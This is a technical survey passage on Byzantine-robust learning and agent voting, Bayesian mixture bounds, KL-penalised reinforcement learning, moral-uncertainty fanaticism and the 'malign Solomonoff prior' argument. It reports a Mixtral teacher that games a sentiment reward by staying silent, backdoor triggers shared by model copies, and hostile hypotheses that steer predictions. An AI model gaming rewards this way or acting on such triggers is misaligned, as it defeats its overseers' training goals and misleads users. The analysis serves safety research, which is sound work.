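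Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) show in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that two colluding workers can defeat the obvious repair, which is to choose the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Suppose eight honest workers propose numbers very close to 0, one faulty worker proposes 1,000, and the other faulty worker proposes 111, which is about the average of all ten proposals. The average minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server picks 111.

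The paper's rule, Krum, scores each gradient only by its distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the one with the lowest score. With ten workers and f = 2, each gradient is compared with six neighbours. The six nearest to 111 are all near 0, so its score is very high, while the honest gradients are close to each other and have low scores.

Krum needs n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of workers and f is the number that are faulty. It can tolerate faults in nearly half the workers because a single reliable server receives all the gradients, so no worker can send different gradients to different members.

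| Setting | Members needed | f = 1 | f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of one shared list | 2f + 1 | 3 | 21 |
| Krum, with a reliable server | 2f + 3 | 5 | 23 |
| Exact agreement, unsigned messages, known time limits | 3f + 1 | 4 | 31 |
| Exact agreement, signed messages, known time limits | f + 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Exact agreement, signed messages, unpredictable delays | 3f + 1 | 4 | 31 |
| Approximate agreement, known time limits | 3f + 1 | 4 | 31 |
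| Approximate agreement, unpredictable delays | 5f + 1 | 6 | 51 |

The proof for Krum also assumes that the honest workers draw their data independently from the same distribution, and that their gradients vary little compared with the size of the true gradient. The second assumption gets harder to satisfy late in training, when the true gradient is small.

### Honest differences limit every rule

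Faulty workers can bias the result without proposing anything extreme. If the honest proposals range from 0.5 to 1.5 around a true value of 1, four faulty workers that all propose 0.6 look ordinary. Over thousands of updates, the honest errors tend to cancel, but the faulty ones add up because they always push in the same direction. The more the honest proposals vary, the further the faulty workers can push without standing out.

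A cleverer rule can't remove this problem. Suppose 13 of 17 workers propose 0 and four propose 1, and up to four are faulty. If the four proposing 1 are faulty, the honest workers all propose 0, so the right answer is 0. But those four might be honest workers with unusual data, while four of the 13 are faulty. The honest average would then be 4/13, or about 0.31. The server receives the same list in both cases, so it gives the same answer in both.

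Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule by its worst-case squared error as a multiple of the variance among honest workers. With f faulty workers out of n, no rule can get this multiple below f/(n − 2f). For 17 workers and four faults, the lower limit is 4/9, or an error of two thirds of the honest standard deviation. They also give the first proof that MultiKrum, a variant of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring gradients, is robust. Practitioners had long preferred it. For the same 17 workers, their bounds put the multiple between 1.6 and 8.4 for Krum and between 1.8 and 5.3 for MultiKrum when it averages 13 gradients, both well above the lower limit.

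Part of the honest variation is just noise, because each worker computes its gradient from a small random sample of its data. Workers can reduce it with momentum, which means sending a running average of their recent gradients instead of the latest one. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, work out how far this helps. They prove that without momentum, the error that remains after long training is proportional to

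κ(σ² + G²) / (1 − κB²).

Here κ is the rule's multiple and σ² is the variance of the sampling noise. G² measures the differences between workers' data that remain even when the gradient of their shared objective is zero, and B measures how fast the workers' disagreement grows with the size of that gradient. Momentum removes σ² from the formula but leaves G². Matching lower bounds show that these algorithms cannot do better in the worst case.

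Ruan and colleagues also trained small networks to recognise images with four faulty workers out of 17. Momentum helped under each of three attacks, but the networks still did worse than networks trained on the honest workers' average. When the workers' data differed a lot, the robust rules lost accuracy even with no faulty workers.

Large differences between honest workers also lower the share of faulty workers that any method can tolerate. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, build on an earlier theorem that puts this limit at 1/(2 + B²). The limit is one half if B = 0, a third if B = 1, and a sixth if B = 2. They show that ordinary gradient descent with a good robust rule comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error if the faulty share is small enough. This leaves little room for better rules in the setting they study,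 so making the honest workers' data or messages more alike is more promising.

Whether to use a robust rule depends on what the faulty workers can do. If they can do only limited damage, plain averaging may work better. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers workers that follow the protocol but have wrong labels in their data. It proves that the plain mean has a lower error bound than leading robust rules when the honest workers' data differ enough. If only one worker has pictures of the digit 7, for example, a rule that discards unusual gradients may discard everything the model could have learned about 7s. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) finds that Byzantine failures harm a model's performance on new data more than poisoned data does.

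### Faults that strike several members at once

Someone has to choose f, the number of faulty participants to tolerate, before running these protocols, and the protocols can't check whether the choice was right. This is a serious problem for groups of AI models. An engineer may have years of records on how often a type of computer fails, but it is much harder to say how many of seven language models could be wrong about the same question.

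*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) illustrates how much a protocol for language models has to assume. Its protocol assumes that every agent has a key for signing messages, that messages arrive within a known time, and that most of the agents that write answers are honest, as are most of those that score them. It also assumes that honest agents' mistakes are no worse than a known probability distribution would produce. That last assumption seems the hardest to justify, since no one has such a distribution for questions the models haven't faced yet.

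An honest model that is wrong must also count towards f. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) treat both mistaken and hostile agents as Byzantine, and assume that each reliable agent has at most F of them among its neighbours. In one set-up with seven agents, they set F to 3 to cover one hostile agent and two weaker models that were trying to help.

The members must also be identifiable. Lamport and colleagues assume that the receiver of a message knows who sent it, because otherwise one traitor could impersonate several loyal generals. A signing key shows which account sent a message but not who controls it. In a 31-member group built to tolerate 10 faults, an attacker who opens 11 of the accounts exceeds that limit.

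Copies of a flawed model have the same effect without any attacker. The bound limits how many members can be faulty at once, whether they have 11 separate defects or share one. Castro and Liskov explicitly assume independent failures, and recommend giving each machine different software, a different password and a different administrator. Copies of one language model share its defects, so their failures are not independent.

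In this protocol, a user accepts an answer once f + 1 members have given it, on the grounds that at least one of them must be honest. If f + 1 members are copies of a model that gets the question wrong, their matching answers can lead the user to accept a wrong answer. The copies can also block a correct decision, because only 2f other members remain, one short of a quorum.

Using different models in a voting protocol helps only to the extent that they fail on different questions. Suppose each of four members has a 5% chance of being faulty on a given question, and the protocol tolerates one fault. If the faults are independent, two or more members are faulty, and the protocol fails, about 1.4% of the time. If all four are copies of one model and fail together, the protocol fails 5% of the time, as often as the model alone. With two copies and two independent models, the rate is slightly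 higher, at 5.2%, because the protocol fails whenever the copied model is faulty and also when both independent models are.

These protocols protect against timed errors as long as no more than f members are faulty. They don't weight members by their record, so a member that lies after years of being right still counts as only one fault. But if the same poisoned documents gave many members the same backdoor, one trigger phrase could make them all faulty at once.

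### Agreement on a false answer

Even when few enough members are faulty, the members can agree on a wrong answer. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a faulty input device, such as a radar, that supplies meaningless readings. Their algorithm can make every processor use the same reading even if that reading is meaningless. They recommend using several separate radars, which helps if the radars don't share the defect.

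In many computer systems, the honest participants' common answer is also the correct one. Honest copies of a file system run the same instructions on the same data, and the correct result is whatever those instructions produce. But the correct answer to a question about the world doesn't depend on what the participants compute. Suppose five honest models in a group of seven all rely on the same outdated medical guideline, while the other two are faulty. A protocol that preserves the honest models' common answer will return the outdated advice, even if one of the faulty models gives the right answer.

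Letting agents judge each other's answers doesn't necessarily solve this. In the protocol by Lee and colleagues, each agent scores its neighbours' answers and discards up to F of the worst. The proof guarantees that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as well as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But the agent assigns the scores itself, so if it shares a misconception with its neighbours, it may score their wrong answers highly.

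Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found a case where their protocol certified a verdict that most of the honest agents had rejected. Five of the eight honest agents voted that the evidence for a claim was insufficient, and three voted that it supported the claim. Two faulty agents also voted "support", which produced a 5–5 tie. The published tie-break rule favoured "support", and its five votes were enough for a valid certificate. They fixed this by requiring a clear margin, a change that took four lines of code and reduced how often the group reached a decision by at most two percentage points.

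They also tried to filter out agents that reached an acceptable verdict through corrupted reasoning, by measuring how far each explanation's meaning was from the others. This failed because the honest explanations differed from each other more than the corrupted ones differed from them, the same problem that limits robust training. A stricter answer format made the faulty agents easier to detect, because it cut the variation among honest explanations about twentyfold without bringing the corrupted ones any closer to them.

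## What averaging over a Bayesian prior guarantees

Unlike a voting protocol, a Bayesian mixture weights its hypotheses by how well they have predicted so far. As a result, if the true hypothesis is in the pool, the total error that the mixture adds over all time has a fixed upper bound, even if the true hypothesis starts with a tiny weight. This bound doesn't depend on how many bad hypotheses the pool contains.

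The guarantee is about log loss, a standard score for probabilistic predictions. If a predictor gave probability p to what happened, its log loss is −ln p. A predictor that gave the outcome 90% loses 0.11, one that gave it 50% loses 0.69, and one that gave it 1% loses 4.6. These losses are in nats, and one bit is 0.69 nats. The loss on a sequence of cases is the sum of the losses at each step, because the probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step.

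### A ceiling on the total error

Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The probability that the mixture gives to any data is a weighted sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses give. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the true hypothesis's own term:

mixture's probability ≥ w × true hypothesis's probability.

Taking −ln of both sides turns this into a statement about losses:

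mixture's total log loss ≤ true hypothesis's total log loss + ln(1/w).

The number of cases doesn't appear in the last term. Hutter derives most of his results in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* from the first inequality.

Under a simplicity prior, a hypothesis with a 100-bit program has a weight of about 2^−100, or one in 10^30. If it is true, the mixture's total loss exceeds the hypothesis's own by at most 100 bits (69 nats), however many predictions the mixture makes. If the data are also fully predictable, the true hypothesis has zero loss, so the mixture loses at most 100 bits in total. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the actual outcome a probability of 50% or less, so this can happen at most 100 times.

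Hutter proves that when the data are partly random, the squared gaps between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones also add up to at most ln(1/w) on average. For yes-or-no questions, a gap of 10 percentage points adds 0.02 to this sum. The mixture should therefore be off by 10 points or more at most about 3,500 times, and by 50 points or more at most about 140 times.

The derivation works for every hypothesis in the pool, true or not. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) uses it to show that a mixture stays within ln(1/w) of whichever hypothesis is best in hindsight. Hutter similarly shows that if the truth is missing but some hypothesis in the pool is within c nats of it, the bound rises only to ln(1/w) + c. But c has to cover every case the mixture will ever predict, and a hypothesis that loses an extra 0.001 nats per case is 1,000 nats behind the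 truth after a million cases.

Without realizability, averaging itself can do harm. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, describes pools for which some predictor does as well in the long run as the best hypothesis, while every Bayesian mixture does worse by a large constant per prediction. These pools must contain too many hypotheses to list one by one. Otherwise, a mixture could give each one some weight, and the ceiling above would apply.

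### When the errors fall

The bound limits the sum of the errors but does not limit when they happen. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, write that the universality of Solomonoff's mixture "precludes useful statements about the prediction quality at particular time instances". They add that a bound on the total is often enough for someone predicting one case after another. That is reasonable if the cases matter about equally.

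Suppose a group of wrong hypotheses holds 90% of the weight when an AI system has to predict whether an action is safe. These hypotheses assign the true answer a probability of zero, and the others assign it a probability of one. The mixture therefore assigns it 10% and incurs a log loss of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. That is a small part of the 69 nats the bound allows, but acting on the prediction could still be ruinous.

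Up to thirty such failures could occur with the same starting weight of 2^−100 on the true hypothesis. Each failure eliminates a wrong group that held 90% of the weight, which multiplies the true hypothesis's weight by ten. After thirty failures, the true hypothesis has 79% of the weight, so no wrong group can hold 90% again.

Total log loss can hide a failure on an important case. In the earlier example of a timed error, a hostile hypothesis misled the mixture on case 51, the one case that mattered. Yet the mixture's log loss over all 51 cases was 5.36 nats, slightly lower than the 5.37 for the honest hypotheses alone, because its gains on the routine cases outweighed its loss on case 51.

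A guarantee for a single prediction depends on the true hypothesis's posterior weight, not its prior weight. The same derivation, started from the present, shows that the mixture gives any outcome at least the true hypothesis's current weight times the probability that this hypothesis gives it. If the current weight is 99%, the next prediction must be close to the true hypothesis's, but if it is 10%, the bound still permits the failure above. We can't tell what this weight is, because we don't know which hypothesis is true.

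Past data often reduce future errors. Chernov and colleagues prove a bound on future excess loss under a simplicity prior. It depends on how much information about the true hypothesis is missing from the past data, plus a small term for the length of the record. In one of their examples, a sequence repeats a complicated image of 512 by 512 pixels. Describing the image takes about 6 million bits, so the original bound allows that much excess loss. After the first image, the new bound falls to a small constant.

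Hutter extends the guarantee from predictions to decisions. The number of extra mistakes the mixture makes grows at most with the square root of the number that someone who knew the true probabilities would make. A similar result holds for other kinds of loss, provided that the loss from each decision stays within a fixed range. If one decision could lose a million times as much as the rest, the bound is too loose to be much use. Hutter also proves that no other predictor can have significantly smaller bounds in general, without further assumptions about the data.

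### Hypotheses that agree on all past data

When two hypotheses predict the data equally well, the ratio between their weights stays the same. Under a simplicity prior, the lengths of their programs determine that ratio. Suppose one program applies a law of physics, and another applies the same law until 2040 and a different one afterwards. If the second program is 20 bits longer, its prior weight is about a million times smaller, and a trillion observations made before 2040 won't change that ratio.

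The variant's weight relative to the original stays the same, however much data arrive. The mixture is safe only if all such variants together had little prior weight, and researchers disagree about whether hostile hypotheses collectively have little weight under a simplicity prior.

An agent's own choices can also keep it from collecting the data it needs to distinguish between hypotheses. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, an idealised agent that averages over all computable environments and picks the action with the highest expected reward. They construct a "dogmatic prior", which assigns high probability to environments where any departure from a certain policy leads to zero reward forever.

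For example, suppose the policy earns half of the maximum reward and the threatening environments have 60% of the weight. Departing from the policy is then worth at most 40% of the maximum, so AIXI sticks to the policy. It never tests the threat, so the threatening environments keep their weight. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but in general not the results of the actions it avoids. Leike and Hutter note that adding deliberate exploration alleviates the problem, though this is unattractive when some of the threats might be real.

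### Optimising against an imitation

This matters when training language models. Developers first train a base model to predict text that people wrote. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for outputs that score well, and penalise it for straying too far from the base model. The penalty is meant to stop the model from finding strange ways to get a high score. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that the penalty becomes unreliable when the base model is a Bayesian imitation of people.

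The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which is the log of the ratio between the new model's probability and the base model's, averaged over what the new model does. If the base model does something once in 22,000 times, a new model that always does it has a divergence of about 10 nats. If the base model never does it, the divergence is infinite. If the base model were a perfect copy of trusted people, a limit on the divergence would therefore rule out anything they never do.

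The log-loss bound ensures that a Bayesian imitator gives reasonable probability to the actions people take, but it still allows the imitator to give some probability to actions they never take. Suppose the imitator gives 0.5% to one such action. Its excess loss on human behaviour is only 0.005 nats per choice. A new model that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people, because it sometimes takes that action.

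Theorem 1 in the paper shows how far an optimiser can exploit this gap if the imitator uses Solomonoff's prior. It considers an event that has never happened before, and a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward once the event has occurred. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any program in the imitator's pool that predicts how people act.
2. Write a variant that runs the same program until the event occurs, and then follows the reward-seeking policy. The variant needs some extra code to recognise the event, state the goal and search for a policy that reaches a target reward. Call the extra length Δ bits.
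3. The variant's prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. The two have made identical predictions so far, so this ratio survives all the training data.
4. Every program in the pool has such a variant, so the variants together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.
5. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives any behaviour at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. A model that switches to this policy has a divergence of at most Δ bits over the rest of its life.

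Step 5 uses the same inequality that guarantees the mixture's accuracy, with the reward-seeking policy in place of the true hypothesis. If Δ is 30, sampling from the imitator might produce the switch only once in a billion times. An optimiser can make the switch every time with a KL divergence from the imitator of only 21 nats. The switch adds this divergence once, and imitating people while waiting for the event adds none.

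The size of the bound doesn't depend on how the people behaved or how long the model runs, and it depends very little on how much human data the imitator has seen. With more data, some simple events are no longer unprecedented, so the simplest event yet to occur takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. It grows this slowly because round numbers, even enormous ones, have short descriptions. For example, "step one trillion" takes hardly more code than "step one million".

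An event that is simple to describe might not occur until long after the model's lifetime, so the proof doesn't show that every real system will encounter one. As evidence that unprecedented events do arise in practice, Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The theorem also shows only that the limit on divergence permits a near-optimal policy, not that training would find it. Such a policy is a problem only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues argue is plausible for a capable agent that could seize control of its own reward.

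Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, makes things worse. Under that constraint, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the base model copies trusted people perfectly. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an imitator that asks for help when plausible hypotheses disagree.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

The paper tests part of this argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The base model wrote the student's side of a conversation, and a copy trained with reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. A classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The teacher had a divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

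The teacher was meant to earn reward by being pleasant. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Many empty replies fit into one conversation, and the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more.

This behaviour used most of its nats in the first few replies. Once the conversation contained a few silent turns, the base model itself was likely to stay silent, so continuing used almost none. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher used most of them on the same switch and succeeded only part of the time.

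With a budget of 10 nats, a model could always follow a pattern that otherwise occurs in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just said "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the trained teacher was further from real people than from the model that imitated them, as the theory predicts.

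GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat teacher's in 85%. The team then doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, which halved the average divergence per token. The 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as in the shorter conversations, and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often. A low divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that a model still behaves like its base model.

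The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the team discarded because the teacher had learned too little. It also leaves out a step of the theoretical argument. In the theorem, the policy is simple because a short program can describe it as "whatever maximises reward", whereas the silence in the experiment is simple regardless of reward and happened to score well. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian mixture, though its training minimises log loss. Still, the result supports the claim that an optimiser with a small KL budget can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show.

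### Small weights and huge stakes

Many decisions depend on averages of quantities such as money or lives saved. The log-loss bound does not apply to these averages, and a hypothesis with a tiny weight can dominate them if its stakes are large enough.

Philosophers know the problem from Pascal's mugging, which Baker (2024) discusses in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*. A mugger promises you an enormous benefit in return for your wallet. If you give the promise a probability of one in 10^15 and the benefit is worth 10^20 units, handing over the wallet has an expected value of 100,000 units. Assigning a lower probability doesn't solve the problem, because the mugger can always promise a larger benefit.

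A simplicity prior makes this worse, because short programs can produce enormous numbers. A few more symbols can turn ten billion into ten to the power of ten billion, while 20 extra bits reduce the prior weight only by a factor of about a million. de Blanc (2009) proves in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* that the expected utility of every policy is undefined if an agent gives some weight to every computable environment, roughly as Solomonoff's prior does, and its utility is a computable function of what it perceives, with no upper or lower limit. These environments include infinitely many whose utility grows faster than their probability shrinks, so their contributions to the expected utility don't shrink toward zero, and the agent can't compare its options.

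de Blanc mentions several ways out, including a smaller set of environments, and suggests that the simplest may be a bounded utility function. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves for a related setting that the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a population of programs. Even if almost all of them approach the same level of fitness, a small chance of one catastrophic program can drive the expected utility towards minus infinity. This can't happen if the average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and varies smoothly.

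The same issue arises when the pool consists of moral theories. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue that someone unsure which moral theory is true should, when possible, weight each theory by its probability and choose the option with the highest average choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is how strong the moral reasons for it are according to a given theory.

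Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, illustrate the danger with a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. In the right room, one collapsed person will die without help. The left room has four registered residents, who have a 50% chance of being home. On a utilitarian theory, the left room scores −1 and the right −2, because going left saves two people on average. On a deontological theory, which imposes a near-absolute duty to help someone in visible danger, the left room scores −10,000 and the right −1,000.

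The robot gives the utilitarian theory 99% of the weight. The average for the left room is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99, and for the right room it is −11.98. The robot therefore goes right, following the theory with 1% of the weight. It would still go right if that theory's weight were only slightly more than one in 9,000.

### What the remedies cost

Szabo and colleagues prove that this can happen with any set of moral theories. Someone can always add theories that decide the outcome, however little weight the new theories get. As a remedy, they suggest a trimmed mean or a weighted median. The drawback is insensitivity to stakes. If a theory with 51% of the weight slightly favours an option, the median favours it too, even if the option is catastrophic according to the theories with the other 49%.

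Bounding the scores, as QACI does by clamping, erases differences beyond the bound. If the robot treats every score below −10 as −10, both rooms get the same score under the deontological theory, so that theory has no effect on the choice. A smoother bound preserves some of the difference, but enormous stakes still count only slightly more than very large ones.

Baker objects that a bound also assumes away part of the moral uncertainty. On some forms of utilitarianism, each additional happy life adds as much value as the last, so the total has no limit. Someone who gives such a theory any weight can't simply declare its scores bounded.

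Baker gives the example of a person who has 99.999% credence in a moderate theory, on which option A scores 10 and option B scores 5, and 0.001% credence in a theory that makes B infinitely valuable. A plain average favours B. A utility function that levels off at 100 favours A, which then has an expected utility of 9.97, compared with about 5 for B. But if the person is also unsure whether to use the bounded or the plain average, and weighs the two methods by their stakes, the 0.001% theory could decide the choice again, because the stakes look infinitely higher under the plain average.

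It is also hard to reject high-stakes theories as false. Baker points out that for any moral theory, there is another that ranks all options the same way but multiplies the stakes by a thousand. The two agree on every case, so we can't tell them apart by judging their verdicts, just as data can't separate hypotheses that make the same predictions.

Variance normalisation rescales each theory's scores across the available options so that every theory has the same spread. With two options, each theory's scores end up 2 points apart. The robot's utilitarian scores become −0.5 and −2.5, and its deontological scores become −5,501 and −5,499. The left room now wins by 1.96 points.

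Normalisation gives theories with equal weight equal influence, even when they differ greatly in how much they demand. Baker imagines someone torn between Peter Singer's view that we must give up a great deal to help the poor and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that advises taking it easy. Normalisation gives Dudeism as much influence as Singer's view, although very little is at stake if Dudeism is right.

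A moral parliament decides by vote instead of averaging scores. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine delegates who represent each theory in proportion to its weight. They favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If delegates can bargain, a small group can trade its votes on matters it cares little about for support on one it cares about greatly, so stakes still have some influence.

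The outcome then depends on how one models the bargaining and which issues can be traded. If there is only one decision and no deal, a theory with 1% of the weight has a 1% chance of determining the choice. That may be a fair share for a sincere moral view, but it is a high risk if the theory favours a disaster.

| Rule | The robot's choice | Weight at which the deontological theory decides |
|---|---|---|
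| Plain average | Right | Just over 0.01% |
| Average with scores cut off at −10 | Left | None is enough while the other theory has any weight |
| Average after variance normalisation | Left | Over 50% |
| Mean that trims 10% from each end | Left | Over 10% |
| Median | Left | 50% |
| Proportional chances voting, no bargaining | Left, with a probability of 99% | Its chance of deciding equals its weight |

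Szabo and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the robot trims a moderate share of the weight, but leave the exact share to future work.

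## Arguments that hostile hypotheses could dominate a simplicity prior

Trimming a tenth of the weight protects a decision from a theory that holds 1% of it, but under a simplicity prior, hostile hypotheses might hold most of the weight, and trimming would not protect against them. Paul Christiano argued this in a 2016 blog post, and Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument at length. The argument involves civilisations in other universes, and several people who find it plausible doubt that it matters for real AI systems. But it explains concretely how a hostile hypothesis could gain weight.

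Solomonoff's prior weights programs by their length alone, no matter how long they take to run. Suppose someone uses this prior to predict what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person and the room. Another could simulate the whole universe from its beginning and then pick out the typing. The second takes far longer to run but may well be shorter, because the early universe is easier to describe than a person in a room. A third could simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and report the typing. If that other universe is simple enough, this third program could be the shortest of all.

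Xu compares this to a programming language in which you have to type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost anything in it is to type one command that runs Python code, and then write the rest in Python. If the original language had safety features that Python lacked, they would rarely help, because nearly every short program would bypass them.

### Christiano's argument in steps

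1. A simplicity prior gives short programs a high weight, however long they run.
2. Some short programs compute whole worlds, and intelligent agents evolve in some of those worlds. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under a few rules, shows how little code a rich world may need.
3. Some of these agents discover that their world has simple laws. They realise that anyone who uses a simplicity prior gives some weight to a program that computes their world and reads its output from some part of it.
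4. Agents who want influence over other worlds therefore have a reason to control that part. They work out where people use simplicity priors to make important decisions, and they write out the data those people have seen so far.
5. The program that computes the agents' world and reads their message may be shorter than the intended program, which computes our world and picks out our data. The agents can write somewhere easy to specify, and they can limit themselves to data that matter.
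6. In that case, hostile programs hold most of the posterior weight, and the agents can insert a wrong prediction whenever it serves them.

Humans could attempt something similar. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. We could control that program's predictions by moving iron. The program is long, so its weight is tiny and nobody would bother, but agents who understood their own physics could look for places that a much shorter program would read.

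In Christiano's argument, the agents decide for themselves when to stop predicting well and turn hostile, so the program doesn't need to contain the plan. This answers the objection that such a program must be longer than one that simply predicts well, although the objection does hold for the program that changed the laws of physics in 2040.

### Counting the bits

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a small difference in length can change its weight a lot. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the comparison when the data come from a camera on Earth.

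| Part of the description | Intended hypothesis | Hostile hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of a world | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Where to read the output, and how | 300 bits | 240 bits |
| The agents attempt this at all (1 in 1,000) | none | 10 bits |
| They imitate our camera and not other data (1 in a trillion) | none | 40 bits |
| Total | 700 bits | 690 bits |

The hostile hypothesis is 10 bits shorter, so its weight is 2^10, or about 1,000, times greater. If these were the only two hypotheses, the intended one would have a weight of about 0.1%. More camera data wouldn't change these weights until the agents deviated. The bound on total log loss would still hold, but it allows 10 bits of excess loss, which is enough for one prediction that gives the truth a probability of about one in a thousand.

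The hostile hypothesis saves 60 bits on the second row because the camera is in an arbitrary place. The intended program has to specify one device on one planet and how its electrical states encode an image, while the agents can choose whatever location and code are easiest to describe.

The last row would need more bits if the agents imitated data at random, and Xu estimates how many they save by being selective. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so there are many versions of Solomonoff's prior, and the agents can ignore every user whose version gives their world a low weight. Xu guesses that this leaves between one in a million and one in a billion users, which saves 20 to 30 bits. People who discuss the argument call this saving the anthropic update. If only one decision in a thousand is important enough to target, the agents save another 10 bits.

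Xu also estimates the length of a program that simulates a world with agents in it. The shortest known program for the Game of Life is 6 bytes long in one specialised language. Adding 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for reading the output gives about 16 bytes, and Xu allows a range from 10 to 1,000. The data showing that someone is using a particular version of the prior for an important decision might contain a million bytes. This suggests that simulating the agents' world takes up a small part of the hostile program's total length, but it doesn't show that the whole program is shorter than the intended one, since both have to account for the same data.

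### A version without a simplicity prior

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without most of this machinery. Suppose humanity has a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. During a crisis with an alien civilisation, we ask it how likely our president is to approve of the outcome ten years from now if we go to war, and how likely if we give up territory instead. We would ordinarily conclude that we would win the war easily and that the aliens' demands are unjust.

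The oracle then considers Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation. Simulating an oracle for a few minutes takes little compute, so for every real oracle facing a momentous decision there could be millions of simulated ones. Someone might run these simulations to influence the real oracles. In each simulation, they would show the president approving if the oracle had advised giving in, and disapproving if it had advised war. The oracle guesses that most civilisations have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, so it expects the simulators to favour the aliens. It concludes that the president is more likely to approve if it advises giving in, so it gives that advice and we hand over the territory in the real world.

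In Matolcsi's version of the argument, simulations dominate because there are many of them, while in Christiano's, one simulation can be enough if it runs in a simple world and in a place that is easy to describe.

Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was asking for probabilities when we cared about expected value. Suppose there are a million simulations for every real crisis, but the real decision affects a billion times as much as a simulated one. Although the oracle is almost certainly in a simulation, the real crisis accounts for 99.9% of what is at stake, so a sensible adviser would act as if the crisis were real.

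Weighting hypotheses by their stakes, as this remedy does, makes an agent vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. Matolcsi notes that simulators with a huge universe of their own could offer large rewards there, but treats this as a minor correction.

### What an attack would require

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, describes moving from scepticism to a partial acceptance. Wyeth calls the attackers' universe Adversaria and the universe where someone uses the prior Predictoria. An attack makes several demands on them:

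- Adversaria has to be simple to compute.
- Intelligent life has to evolve there. If the program contained a ready-made definition of intelligence, a program for Predictoria could use the same definition to find the predictor directly.
- Life probably has to evolve fairly early, since a very late moment may take many bits to specify.
- The inhabitants have to care a great deal about influencing other universes.
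- They need enough computing power to run many simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with other universes that are attempting the same thing.
- Predictoria has to be computable and preferably simple, or the attackers would need far more simulations to include it.
- The predictor has to be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately.

Xu would answer that the argument needs only one suitable world, and there are a great many short programs. But that world has to meet all the conditions at once, and its program has to be short enough to compete with the intended program.

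Wyeth also argues that the attackers' hypothesis loses weight over time. If it gives an intervention a probability of one half at each of 20 crucial moments and nothing happens, its weight relative to the honest hypothesis falls by a factor of about a million. Wei Dai points out that the attackers can keep starting new simulations from the latest moment, so there are always some in which they haven't intervened yet. Wyeth replies that a hypothesis also has to specify when the intervention comes, and that moments with short descriptions become rare. But these moments run out extremely slowly, like the unprecedented events in the theorem by Cohen and colleagues, so the possibility of an intervention could affect predictions for many years.

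Wyeth's overall guess is that the prior "probably isn't malign in practice", though the argument has no obvious logical flaw.

### Whether the attack is worth the cost

Solomonoff's prior doesn't penalise computation, but the agents would have to use their own computers to study other universes in detail, and those computers could do something useful in their own universe instead. Xu replies that the amount of computation needed is roughly fixed while the number of targets is vast, and that some universes will have far more computing power than others.

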